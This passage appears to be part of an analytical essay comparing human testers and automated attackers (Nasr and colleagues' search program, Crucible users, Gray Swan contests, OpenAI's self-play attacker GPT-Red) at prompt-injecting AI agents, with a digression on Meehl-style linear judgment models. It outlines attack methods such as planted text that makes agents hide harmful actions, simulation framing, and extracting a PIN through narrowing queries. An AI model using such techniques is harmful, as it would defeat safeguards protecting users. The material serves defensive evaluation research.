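Some of the formula's strengths carry over to automated search. A program can run its thousandth attempt as thoroughly as its first, and it doesn't skip scenarios out of boredom. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists slowness, expense and inconsistency among the drawbacks of manual work. In the study by Lin and colleagues, one professional noticed a vulnerable server that others also reported, but never went back to it. ARTEMIS immediately assigned a separate sub-agent to each promising lead and at one point had eight working at once.

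Meehl's fixed formulas did well because they combined a few chosen cues in the same way every time. An attacking language model isn't a formula in this sense, because it usually writes something different at each attempt and bases the next one on the target's reply as a whole, much as a clinician judges a case from the whole file. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so one could call it an enormous rule, but nobody chose its cues or weights, and it can treat the same case differently on two runs.

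Automated attack programs also draw heavily on human expertise. Anthropic tests its models with Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines search and reinforcement learning with insights from human testers. If Shade outperformed a group of specialists, the reason could equally be its consistency, the number of attempts it made, or the insights it used from earlier specialists.

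### Image classifiers and computer security

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compare two fields in which people have long looked for failures. One is the study of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Around 2013, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Simple algorithms that needed little computation were far better than any person at finding such changes, because an algorithm can calculate how each pixel affects the error and adjust thousands of pixels slightly, and checking the label takes no judgment. But to break a new defense, someone usually still had to write code suited to it and then run it.

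In computer security, people used automated tools but invented most new attacks themselves. The exceptions were simple searches, such as guessing passwords or feeding a program masses of random input until it crashes.

Researchers first treated language models like image classifiers. An image can be changed gradually by making a pixel slightly brighter, but text can't, and changing one word can alter a reply unpredictably. One well-known gradient-based attack, GCG, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of about 20 word fragments. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that expert humans routinely outperformed such methods and concluded that attacking language models had more in common with computer security than with attacking image classifiers.

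Computer security has been changing as well. Two months later, Lin and colleagues reported that the better version of ARTEMIS had come second on their scoring system, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and stronger successors to the models it used have since come out. The long human lead in security is therefore weak evidence about whether people or programs will be better at finding failures in the future. The comparison with image classifiers is more useful because it shows that programs do best when small changes have predictable effects and success is easy to check.

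### What a fair comparison must hold constant

People and programs should attack the same scenarios, because difficulty can vary enormously even for a single model. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If people had attacked one of these settings and a program the other, we would have learned almost nothing about their relative skill from the results.

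Both sides also need the same access to the target and the same feedback. The search program that Nasr and colleagues used against filters received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The people in their contest didn't know whether a defense was present. Against one defense, the program succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with it.

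One attack method can outscore another just because it gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one method had succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 replies was harmful, while GCG got only one reply to its final text. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success.

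But an equal number of queries isn't necessarily fair either. It favors people, who may need several minutes to write what a program writes in seconds, and equal hours favor programs for the same reason. Lin and colleagues equalized time by counting only the first 10 hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs, because the professionals had worked for about that long. They also report that one version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, far below the roughly $60 that an average American penetration tester earns, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour. A comparison can't equalize queries, hours and money at once, so it should at least report all three.

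The rule for success must also be the same, and the grader must apply it equally well to both sides. If *a* is the true success rate, a grader will on average report

*t* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*),

where *t* is the share of real successes that it recognizes and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose people and a program both truly succeed half the time. If the grader has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 for the people's attacks, it will report 46%. If it has *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 for the program's, it will report 60%. The grader is right 80% of the time in both cases, yet the program appears to be well ahead. Such a difference is plausible because, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, attacks that use meaningless strings may confuse a target into producing odd replies that graders mistake for harmful ones.

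A comparison must specify whether "people" means the average person, the best person or the whole group. ARTEMIS beat nine of ten professionals individually, but its better version had 9 valid findings, while the ten professionals together had 49. An average can also be misleading in an open contest, where many entrants are beginners and some submit the same thing repeatedly. Individual results are more relevant to a company hiring one tester, and the whole crowd's result is more relevant to one planning a public contest.

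### The arithmetic of pooling

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to a crowd. If 200 people attack a scenario and each has an independent 2% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds, even though almost everyone fails.

Pooling attempts helps programs too. Nasr and colleagues gave 29 scenarios to both a crowd of people and their search program. One run of the program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person in the crowd succeeded on every scenario. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three runs would be 97%. Much of the crowd's lead could therefore come from having more tries. Nasr and colleagues say that further runs would probably help the program considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

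The 97% figure holds only if every scenario is equally hard. At the other extreme, if the program always succeeded on 69% of scenarios and never on the rest, three runs would still give 69%. Between these extremes, the program might have a 95% chance on six scenarios in ten and a 30% chance on the other four. The average is again 69%, but three runs now give 86%. Similarly, if each person has a 4% chance on half the scenarios and no chance on the other half, the average is still 2%, but the crowd of 200 succeeds on only about half the scenarios. Unequal difficulty always makes the result lower than the average suggests, because extra tries add little where success is already likely and nothing where it is impossible.

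Published results show how large the shortfall can be. In a Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. The table compares this result and three others with the success rates expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

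| Target | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | almost 100% | 23 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios | Anthropic |

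In the last row, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in the same scenario.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. Averaged over all requests, that chance usually shrinks much more slowly, because a few requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt and make up most of the remaining failures.

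If an attempt's chance of success *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 1/(*k* + 1). Reducing that share to 1% takes 99 attempts, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 999. If every request had a 50% chance instead, 7 attempts would bring the share below 1% and 10 would bring it below 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues found one exception to the slow decline, an older Llama model for which no request was very hard to break. Attackers broke it on every request within their budget.

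Attempts also aren't independent when attackers think alike or use the same tools. Willison (2026), writing about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts by the public, warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. In the university network that Lin and colleagues used, six of the ten professionals broke into a server through its web interface, but none got into an older server with the same weakness, because their browsers wouldn't load its outdated page and they gave up. More people with the same browsers would probably have failed too. Both versions of ARTEMIS, which worked from a command line and didn't need a browser, got in.

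## People against programs on the same targets

Since 2025, researchers have compared people and programs on the same language models several times, with conflicting results. On a practice website, people who automated their attacks solved more challenges than people who typed them by hand. In a 2025 contest, a crowd of people broke every scenario, while a search program broke about two thirds of them. In July 2026, OpenAI announced an attack program that succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Attack programs improved over this period, but the studies also counted human success in very different ways.

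### The loop both sides run

People and programs attack in much the same way. They propose an attack, test it on the target, score the result and revise. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, a person typed text into a box on a web page and watched an AI agent's reasoning and actions as the agent came across it. The page then reported whether the attack had worked, and the person could edit the text and try again.

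The team's search program replaces the person with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. In each round, the program shows the model a selection of earlier attacks, some the best so far and others picked at random, and prompts it to write improved versions. Each earlier attack comes with the target's response and a score from 1 to 10 that a second model assigned. The program uses a score because a plain yes or no would not show which failed attacks came close. To keep the attacks varied, the program sorts them into a grid by properties such as length and keeps only the best one in each cell.

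A search program like this improves its stock of attacks without changing the model that writes them, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model itself. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacking model gets five tries at a target per session and sees the reply and a score after each one. The session's result is the best of the five scores. The model goes through 32 sessions for each test case, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever did better than average. What the model learns on one test case can therefore help it with the next.

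In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured how much revising attacks helps. They gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries, which it used either for independent attempts or for a series of attempts in which it could learn from each reply. The series succeeded more often, and its advantage was largest when the model had many queries.

### People who automate their attacks

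The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a free website where the security company Dreadnode lets anyone practice attacking language models. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many challenges, users had to extract a secret the model was instructed to protect. In others, they had to get the model to read a forbidden database table or run a system command. Users could type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them, and Dreadnode provided sample code for such programs.

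Only about 2% of attempts succeeded, but many people kept trying until they solved a challenge, so Mulla and colleagues measured success for each pair of one user and one challenge. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the pairs in which they used automation, sometimes alongside manual work, and in 47.6% of the pairs in which they worked only by hand. They used automation in only 347 pairs, or 5.2% of the total, although the paper's abstract gives this figure as the share of users.

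The results for individual challenges suggest that automation's higher success rate did not come from people automating the easier challenges. If people working by hand had chosen challenges in the same proportions as people using automation, and had kept their actual success rate on each challenge, they would still have solved only about 48%.

A more serious problem is that users chose their own method. Someone who writes a program to attack a chatbot probably has more skill and patience than someone who visits the site out of curiosity. Half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved anything. The most active user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total.

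Mulla and colleagues also had to work out afterwards who had used automation. They first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions with 10 or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier to extend the labels to other sessions, and asked two language models to judge the ones that might be automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. Because making many requests counts as evidence of automation, and a person who gave up after five messages counts as a manual failure, the study partly compares people who kept going with people who stopped.

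The labels look doubtful for some challenges. In one called "popcorn", where the goal was to read a protected database table, 85% of the 26 users were labeled automated, and nobody succeeded by hand. Perhaps the judging models misclassified typed database commands as automated. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labeled some manual sessions as automated.

Mulla and colleagues' remarks about speed contradict one another. They report that successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, which is a ratio of nearly 8, but they give it as 5.2. They conclude that automation was faster on challenges that call for systematic exploration, yet their figures show that people were 13 minutes faster on those challenges. They quote a manual solving time of 167 minutes for the popcorn challenge, although their table lists no manual solutions for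 it. These data therefore can't establish which kinds of task people solve faster. The overall difference in speed can also be explained without any special human talent, since they point out that few people will write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes.

Individual sessions illustrate how the two methods differ. One user got a model to reveal a secret on the twelfth message by turning the request into a guessing game. A session classified as automated succeeded on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small changes in wording, when most people would have given up. But both methods faced weak targets, since most of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which were already well behind the best models in 2025.

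### A crowd against a search program

In Nasr and colleagues' study, the researchers ran the program themselves, so the comparison doesn't depend on which users chose to automate. More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. The attacks were indirect prompt injections against AI agents that handle office work such as email, calendars and travel bookings, and many of the agents had an added defense. The contestants collectively succeeded in all 29 shared scenarios, while the program, limited to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 69%.

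The program's success depended heavily on the model it attacked. In a larger set of tests on agents without added defenses, it succeeded every time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically after about 13 queries, but only 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini. With one of the defenses, its success rate on GPT-5 Mini fell to 47%. It usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, so a higher limit would probably have added little.

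Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. Three people are too few for a general conclusion, and they didn't put equal effort into every scenario. Still, the result suggests the program was already as good as a fairly committed individual.

The paper's appendix seems to contradict that perfect score. It lists a human success rate of 0.0% for two versions of GPT-5 behind one filter, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro with another defense. But these are rates per submission, rounded to one decimal place, so 0.0% can mean anything below one success in 2,000. Hundreds of entrants could each submit repeatedly, so a few successes could still round to 0.0%. The contest was also stricter than the comparison with the program. An attack scored points in the contest only if it left the agent able to finish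 both its user's task and the attacker's, whereas the comparison counted only the attacker's task. Some attacks could therefore fail in the contest but count as successes in the comparison. Either explanation would remove the contradiction, and Nasr and colleagues don't say which one applies.

Success rates per submission are a poor measure of human skill in this contest. The organizers gave more points for shorter attacks, and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people had a reason to continue after they had succeeded. Some failed submissions may have been attempts to shorten an attack that already worked. The appendix also shows that people succeeded more often against some defended targets than against undefended ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 43.7% with one. The defense is unlikely to have made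 the agent that much easier to attack. It is more likely that different people made the submissions, or that the same people had gained experience.

### Differences in skill among human testers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, which Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with support from several AI developers and the UK and US government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. No program competed, but OpenAI later used a copy of the contest to test its own program.

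Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking for urgent email, and let the attacker write one piece of text that the agent would read while doing it. The attack had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, such as marking an important message as read. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to hide this from the user. Attackers could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to cause, which is more than a real attacker would normally know. They could also try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

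The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often against agents that called software tools (4.8%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%). Of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the contest, the crowd still broke 13 at least once on Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating at a nearly constant rate, so the crowd had not run out of working attacks by the end, though many of these were variations on earlier ones.

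The 50 most active people made about 88% of all attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414. This group also produced attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. The largest had 63 members, all from one person, who had presented the agent's situation as a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A contest without a handful of such people might have made the same models look considerably safer.

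Attacks that beat the most resistant models were also more valuable, because they often worked on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Counting every success equally therefore underrates the people who break the hardest targets.

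The contest gives at most weak support to Panfilov and colleagues' prediction that people will become less effective as targets become more capable. Across the 13 models, higher scores on a test of scientific knowledge went with only slightly fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.31, which could easily be chance). Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. People may well find future models harder to attack, but probably because developers trained those models to resist attacks, and not simply because the models know more.

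It is hard to tell from a résumé who will be good at attacking AI models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the most successful attacker on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. In the platform's first contest, in 2024, clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge, although Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate in any subject could become competent without years of experience.

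### Training an attacker through self-play

The program that OpenAI announced in July 2026 is called GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues built it from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker and its targets learn together. One round of training for prompt injection works as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, such as searching the web or fixing some code, and a target model to carry it out.
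2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as one search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the target to send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the target, looks at the result and revises. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red gets no reward for these.
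5. The system inserts the final attack, and the target continues its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target does what the attacker wanted. The target earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
7. The system updates both models, so that each becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward.

The target has to finish its task because otherwise it could learn to resist attacks by doing nothing. As the target learns to resist one trick, GPT-Red succeeds less often and has to find another to get more reward. Simple attacks therefore appeared early in training and more elaborate ones later.

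Self-play alone doesn't stop an attacker from settling on a few tricks, which often happened when Wallace and colleagues used a single target. They got more varied attacks by training against many targets with different weaknesses, since no one trick worked on all of them. In an early test with nine targets, attacks that succeeded on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's weak points. Training only the attacker against a fixed target produced an attacker that did well against that target and worse against others.

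The whole process used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

### What the 84% and the 13% measure

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its copy of the Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports success in 84% of scenarios for GPT-Red and 13% for people. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

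Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model from which they had built GPT-Red, on the same scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target. It did much better when it could query the target and revise, though still not as well as GPT-Red. Much of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore seems to come from practicing on the target, and the rest from training. GPT-Red tended to use more queries than GPT-5.5, but it also succeeded more often with the same number.

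People in the original contest could also practice on the target, but GPT-Red got more feedback from its tools. During training it could often see everything the target did after reading an attack, the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text, and comments from models acting as judges. It could also write code to produce and test many variants at once. People in the contest typed into a text box on a web page and didn't know which model was behind it.

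Wallace and colleagues don't say how many people attacked GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues report that 130 to 160 people attacked most of the models in the contest, but GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves and received fewer attempts than any other model.

It is even less clear what the 13% measures. The announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while the paper calls it an "average ASR" (attack success rate) without explaining what OpenAI averaged. The figure can hardly be the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. The crowd in the original contest broke 35% of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, its lowest result for any model, so it must have broken at least 35% against GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues' collection of successful attacks supports this. It includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine per scenario, so they must come from at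 least 13 scenarios.

OpenAI's 13% can't be the contest's success rate per attempt either, because that rate was at most 8.5% for every model. Across all 13 models, 12.8% of the attacks people submitted for judging succeeded, which is close to OpenAI's figure. But GPT-5.1 belonged to one of the more resistant families, so its rate was probably lower.

Another possibility is that OpenAI reran a set of attacks from the contest on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues had the human attacks, since they write that they removed them from the contest data and replaced them with new ones from GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red. A rerun would also explain why GPT-5.5 matched people when it wrote one attack without testing it, since both figures would then measure how often a single attack works. People may have written many of the attacks for other models. They may also have faced GPT-5.1 with different settings, since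 the contest turned off its step-by-step reasoning and OpenAI generally tested robustness with reasoning set high.

If this reading is right, 13% is the success rate of a typical human attack, possibly one meant for a different model, and 84% is GPT-Red's success rate after practicing on GPT-5.1 itself. The comparison would still show that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but we could learn little from it about how GPT-Red compares with a crowd, or with one skilled person who has time to study the target.

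Two other tests support the view that GPT-Red is strong, though no people took part in either. In one, GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. In the other, a set of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones.

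Wallace and colleagues note that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may try scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't. They also trained it less on long conversations, images and jailbreaks than on other prompt injections. The 84% applies to an older target. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, GPT-Red's average success rate on the copied contest fell below 4%.

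### Later comparisons

Outsiders can't easily repeat the GPT-Red experiment because OpenAI keeps the model for internal use, but other teams have trained their own attackers. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on a different automated method, lists four besides GPT-Red, including one trained against increasingly resistant targets until it can break leading models.

*Render Before Reading* (September 2026) tests a defense that turns text into an image before the model reads it, using paid experts instead of an open crowd. Seven specialists worked for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and automated attackers worked on largely the same combinations of task and attack goal. The specialists submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 (13%) succeeded against at least one model, at about $52 per successful attack.

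This rate is higher than those in the Gray Swan contest, as one might expect from hired experts. But an attack counted as a success if it worked on any one of several models, with the text presented either normally or as an image, which is easier than breaking one particular model. The specialists produced about 20 attacks an hour, at roughly $140 an hour, so tens of thousands of human attacks for training would cost a developer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

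Developers still pay for human attacks. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI's announcement, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, again on indirect prompt injection. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the 2025 contest's prize money.

### Why the result reversed

The table shows the three comparisons side by side. The figures for people vary far more than those for programs, and so do the methods used to count them.

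| Study | Programs | People | What the human figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 69.5% | 47.6% | Each person's work on each challenge |
| Nasr and colleagues | 69% | 100% | Scenarios that anyone in the crowd broke |
| OpenAI | 84% | 13% | An unexplained average |

The way successes are counted is enough to change whether people or the program did better in 2025. The program lost to the crowd but beat two of the three individuals. If Nasr and colleagues had compared the program's 69% with the human success rate per submission, which never rose above 44% in their tables, the program would have won easily. Conversely, OpenAI's human figure would have been at least 35%, and perhaps much higher, if OpenAI had counted every scenario that anyone in the contest broke on GPT-5.1. The drop in the human figure from 100% to 13% is therefore no evidence that people became worse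 at attacking models.

The targets changed as well. Feffer and colleagues found that in red-teaming exercises, people typically test simpler systems through a chat window, while programs attack a much wider range of systems through a direct software connection. In the two later comparisons, people and programs both attacked agents. But Nasr and colleagues used several models, some of them easy to break, and added defenses that mostly turned out to be weak. OpenAI used one fairly resistant model, and the contest's rules required most attacks to stay hidden from the user. Harder scenarios would lower the human score but should also lower the program's, so they could explain a reversal only if they lowered the human score more. That is possible, because developers have often trained their models on attacks that people wrote, and OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-5.1 against an attacker as strong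 as GPT-Red.

The best evidence that programs improved comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which kept the scenarios, target and counting method the same. GPT-5.5 did much better once it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The search program from 2025 could also query its targets and revise its attacks, but it relied on an older model that was not specially trained to attack. Stronger attackers are therefore probably the main reason for the program's high score in 2026, and the counting method is probably the main reason for the low human score. The amount by which programs improved between the two studies is unknown, because nobody has tried GPT-Red on the 29 scenarios from 2025 or the older search program on OpenAI's copy of the contest.

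## Harms that depend on a combination of facts

In the contests, an attack counted as a success when the agent took one specific action. Some harms, however, can only be recognized from a combination of facts. Suppose an accounting firm has an AI agent that emails files to two rival clients, Ash and Birch, and sending either client the other's accounts is a serious leak. If the agent picks recipients at random, half of each client's files go to the wrong client, so knowing only whose file was sent doesn't help a tester judge whether it was leaked. Knowing only who received it doesn't help either. The tester needs both facts. Recognizing the leak takes configural reasoning, because the meaning of the recipient's name depends on whose file it is.

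No weighted sum can represent this rule. Let the file have a value of 0 if it is Ash's and 1 if it is Birch's, let the recipient be coded the same way, and let the weights *a* and *b* and the constant *c* be any numbers.

| File | Recipient | Weighted sum | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Ash | *c* | No |
| Ash | Birch | *b* + *c* | Yes |
| Birch | Ash | *a* + *c* | Yes |
| Birch | Birch | *a* + *b* + *c* | No |

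The sum can flag the leaks only if it is above some threshold in both "yes" rows and below it in both "no" rows. This is impossible, because the two "yes" sums would then have a larger total than the two "no" sums, and both totals are *a* + *b* + 2*c*.

A fixed rule can still handle the case if someone adds a term for the combination. With *x* for the file and *y* for the recipient, *x* + *y* − 2*xy* equals 1 for every leak and 0 otherwise. Applying this formula would count as statistical prediction. When the psychologists argued about patterns, they mostly disagreed about whether experts could beat formulas without a combination term.

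### Reading personality profiles

Meehl thought that skilled clinicians could judge how facts combine. His main example was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that psychologists score on separate scales and plot as a profile. Its users believed that the meaning of a high score on one scale could depend on the scores on the others. If so, Meehl argued in 1959, adding up single scales ought to be a very poor substitute for reading the whole profile. He expected a linear formula to beat a beginner, who would be inconsistent and choose poor weights, but to lose to a skilled clinician.

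Meehl collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, and had 29 clinical psychologists rate every one. The psychologists believed that this task depended on patterns, so it should have suited them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, built his linear models of clinicians from these ratings and also compared the ratings with a simple index, which adds a patient's scores on three scales and subtracts the scores on two others. The index had a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.39 for the best. The best possible weights on all 11 scales would have reached only 0.46.

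The psychologists did better with one group of 181 patients. In that group, the typical psychologist was more accurate than a linear model of his or her own ratings (0.20 against 0.13), and the best psychologist was more accurate than the index (0.34 against 0.27). But with 29 psychologists, one will often do well in a single group by luck, and the index was more accurate than every psychologist over all 861 patients.

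Goldberg also describes a 1961 experiment that Yntema and Torgerson designed so that the right answer depended on a pattern. People practiced judging 180 combinations of size, shape and color, with feedback. By the end, one person's judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with the right answers, while a linear model of the same judgments reached 0.89. The person had presumably learned some of the pattern but applied it unevenly. The model left out the pattern, but removing the unevenness improved its accuracy more than leaving out the pattern reduced it.

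### Why linear models can imitate experts

Experts who explain their reasoning often describe patterns. When the psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz turned diagnosticians' spoken accounts into computer programs, he got branching trees of rules. In 1968 Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer looked for patterns in the judgments of radiologists, who rated how likely a stomach ulcer was to be malignant from signs on an X-ray. They used analysis of variance, which separates the effect of each sign alone from the extra effect of signs in combination. If an irregular edge raises a radiologist's suspicion a lot in a large ulcer and not at all in a small one, the difference is an effect of the combination. The radiologists combined signs in this way in many instances, but the combinations had little influence on their ratings overall.

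Experts can rely on patterns and still look almost linear. For example, an expert might raise the alarm only when two independent signs are both present, each of which appears in half of all cases. This expert reasons entirely by pattern, yet a simple count of the signs has a correlation of 0.82 with the alarms, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes the count reproduce every alarm. A weighted sum fails completely only when a sign reverses its meaning, as the recipient's name does at the accounting firm, and such reversals are probably rare in medicine.

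A linear model's success in imitating an expert is therefore weak evidence that the expert merely adds up cues. Repeated judgments are more informative. According to Goldberg, a linear model typically predicts a clinician's judgments about as well as the same clinician's judgments of those cases on another occasion. A clinician who consistently followed a pattern the model missed would agree with their own judgments more closely than the model does, so most of what the model fails to predict seems to be inconsistency.

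Even so, patterns can be useful to a red team, which may be looking for the one case in a hundred where a pattern appears. A correlation is calculated over all cases, so a formula that ignores the pattern can be right about the other 99 and have only a slightly lower correlation.

### How much insight an expert needs

In the lens model equation, *C* measures an expert's pattern reading, and the counselor in the earlier example needed a *C* of about 0.24 to match a linear model of the counselor's own forecasts. In general, the break-even value is

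*C* = *G* · [*R*e / √(1 − *R*e²)] · √[(1 − *R*s) / (1 + *R*s)],

which comes from setting the expert's accuracy equal to the model's, *G* · *R*e, and solving for *C*. The value rises if the cues predict the outcome well in a linear way, because the model then does well, and falls if the expert is consistent, because the model then has less noise to remove.

Real experts usually fall short of it. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The table shows the formula's results for their averages and Goldberg's. The break-even values are rough because the formula is exact only for a single judge.

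| Judges | *G* | *R*e | *R*s | Break-even *C* | Average *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imaginary counselor | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0 (assumed) |
| Goldberg's 29 psychologists | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, novices | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

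Experts came much closer than novices. On these averages, replacing an expert with a linear model of that expert would raise the correlation with the outcome by only about 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a novice. But part of this difference may come from the tasks. Many laboratory papers reported no value for *C*, so Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. That assumption is reasonable for an artificial task, but it isn't evidence of whether the participants could have read a pattern.

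A high *C* also doesn't prove that someone reads patterns, because *C* rises whenever a judge uses a relevant fact that the researcher left out of the model. *C* averaged 0.03 when researchers gave people the cues, but 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that the second group used information the researchers hadn't recorded. Some of the experts' apparent skill at reading patterns may therefore be extra knowledge, which matters when a developer decides what to hire experts for.

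A weighted sum also suited most of these tasks, since their average *R*e was 0.79. At the accounting firm, *R*e is zero, so the break-even value is also zero and a tester with any insight would beat the linear model. The psychologists' results are therefore a poor guide to harms in which the meaning of a fact reverses depending on other facts.

### Who asks, what came earlier and what the answers add up to

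In conversations with AI systems, one additional fact can often make a harmless request dangerous. A chatbot that explains how to find someone's new address may be helping an old friend send a wedding invitation, or helping a man find a woman who has a restraining order against him. If he mentioned the order ten messages earlier, both facts are in the conversation, although neither the mention nor the request would be alarming alone. If he never mentioned it, neither a person nor a program could recognize the danger from the conversation. To test how the chatbot responds to such a man, a tester has to invent him, decide what he reveals and when, and judge the whole exchange.

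A series of answers can also reveal something that no single answer does. Wallace and colleagues give an example in which GPT-Red discovered a secret four-digit PIN through repeated queries, each of which narrowed down the possibilities. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so if every answer rules out nine tenths of the remaining PINs, four answers are enough. A filter that checked each reply for the PIN would find nothing wrong until the end.

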